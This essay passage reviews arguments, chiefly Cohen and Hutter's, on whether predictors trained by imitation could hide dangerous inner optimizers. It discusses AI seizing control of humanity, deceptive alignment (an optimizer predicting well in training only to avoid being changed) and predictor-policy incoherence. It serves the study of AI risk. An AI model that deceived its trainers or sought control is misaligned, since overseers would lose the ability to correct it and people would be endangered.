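Other mistakes come from a search that stops too early, and copying that process would put a search inside the predictor. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that this would still not make the predictor dangerous. They are responding to Yudkowsky's remark that anything able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of what those actions do, and returns a plan. It doesn't carry the plan out, so if the plan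 is to get computers manufactured by sending a series of emails, no computers get made until something sends them.

A chess predictor could likewise work out how Black might trap White's queen, then use the result only to estimate how likely Black is to play a certain move. It would represent a goal-directed process, but that process wouldn't govern it, because it doesn't choose its predictions to help Black win. Hubinger and colleagues also define an inner optimizer's objective as the standard it uses to select its own outputs. The argument's conclusion is therefore ambiguous. A predictor that simulates a planner contains a search, but that search need not control what the predictor does.

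The distinction matters less when someone uses the predictions to choose actions. A program that plays Maia's top prediction on Lichess carries out the imitated player's plan, if there is one. Cohen and Hutter's broader argument covers this case. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had that control. A program that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very badly.

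### A planner that directs attention

A predictor could also come to contain an optimizer without copying a person. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct Yudkowsky's attention argument as follows. Very good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and those choices serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources, so the process that makes these choices would try to gain that control.

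Cohen and Hutter reply first that an accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, which makes seizing control less useful. Their main reply concerns what the process would believe about its own actions. It could use either of two models:

- In the first, its actions affect only the predictor's computation, up to the moment when the prediction comes out.
- In the second, its actions change the state of a physical computer on Earth and can affect the rest of the world.

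Both models fit everything that has happened during training, because the process has never seen its actions affect anything outside the computation. The first is simpler, so Cohen and Hutter expect the process to use it and never look for ways to influence the world.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the second model needs an extra rule even if a good predictor of people must already understand Earth, including its computers. Choosing an action requires knowing what would happen under actions the process never takes, but even a complete description of Earth includes only the actions it does take. The extra rule connects the other actions to the machine. This makes the second model more complex, but doesn't rule out a very capable system inferring that model. People often work out the effects of actions that nobody has tried.

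### Does imitating a weak planner give a weak planner?

If a predictor learns to plan from human examples, it might learn to plan better than the people in them. David Krueger, whose argument Cohen and Hutter also discuss, suggests that "achieve this goal in the best way" may be a simpler idea than "achieve it as a person would". A learner that prefers simple explanations might then adopt the first idea, which is more dangerous.

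Cohen and Hutter reply that human behavior is easy to distinguish from optimal planning. Mistakes are especially strong evidence. Suppose a predictor begins by treating near-perfect planning as a million times more plausible than human planning, because it is simpler. In the invented chess position, near-perfect planning gives 97% to the best move, 2% to the quiet move and 1% to the tempting capture. Human planning gives the true shares of 50%, 10% and 40%. On average, each move the predictor sees changes the logarithm of the odds by

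$$0.5\ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.97} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.02} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.40}{0.01} \approx 1.31$$

in favor of human planning. The million-to-one advantage is typically gone after about 11 moves. Rewarding a predictor for getting mistakes right therefore pushes it away from the hypothesis that people plan perfectly.

This reply assumes that the choice is between an optimal planner and a faithful model of the person. A common rejoinder is that training may favor an agent that is neither. A full description of someone's brain would be extremely long. A shorter program might work out how people behave from how evolution and education shaped them, or search for the reasoning strategy that best fits each situation. This program would also predict the mistakes, so observing them wouldn't rule it out. The main dispute is whether reasoning this flexible requires goals of its own. If it does, the simplest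 accurate predictor could be an agent.

More strangely, a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings are producing its data and will later insert well-timed errors to serve their own ends. Christiano has described this possibility but doesn't claim it is likely. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would need some rule for choosing which world to imitate. A predictor could use that rule directly, which gives a simpler explanation without the beings.

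An inner optimizer might also predict well during training only to avoid being changed, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter argue that in an imitation learner, some other part of the network would have to model people accurately, and the optimizer would only approve the result. Training should then replace the optimizer with something simpler that always approves. They admit that this depends on the network's design, and that the argument is harder to make if the two parts share parameters.

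Training that ends with a safe predictor might still produce a dangerous one along the way. A network could learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) raises this concern about predictors that are still imperfect. It proposes training that never rewards or penalizes a predictor for the effects its predictions have on the world. Such a predictor could forecast what its own answers would cause without choosing those answers for their effects. The paper also argues that deceptive predictors are exponentially rare, but that is less reassuring if some feature of training makes them more likely.

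### Turning a predictor into an agent

Developers often use a predictor as an agent by letting it take the actions it predicts. They can ask for more than typical human behavior by telling it the desired outcome in advance. Tom Shlomi, in another reply to Yudkowsky, gives the example of a predictor trained on chess records that name the winner first. He suggests that a good enough one could play at a superhuman level if told that its side had won.

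Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show why this can fail even when the predictions are perfect. In one example, an expert knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and so always profits. A model is trained on the trades but not on what the expert knew, and it correctly learns that every trade made a profit. When the model trades on its own without that information, it loses half the time, but it still predicts a profit whatever it does. It treats its own action as evidence of knowledge it doesn't have. Douglas and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion, a problem that earlier researchers had identified.

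Their new problem, predictor-policy incoherence, arises because the predictor doesn't know who will make the later moves. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond is

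$$P(\diamondsuit \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\frac12\cdot\frac14}{\frac12\cdot\frac14+\frac12\cdot\frac12} = \frac13.$$

A model told to act like a winner therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. If it started with a diamond, it would choose diamonds in the other rounds and always win, but it picks its first move as if a random player will make the later ones. A larger model or more data of the same kind would not help, because the model's predictions about the players are already correct.

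Training the model on its own games helps. In this game, each round of retraining doubles the odds that the model starts with a diamond.

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model trained on random players | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reduces both problems and leads to the best possible policy in the limit. They also found improvements when retraining small networks on simple games. Post-training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback also train language models on their own outputs. The claim that imitating a weak planner gives at most a weak planner may therefore no longer hold after this kind of training.
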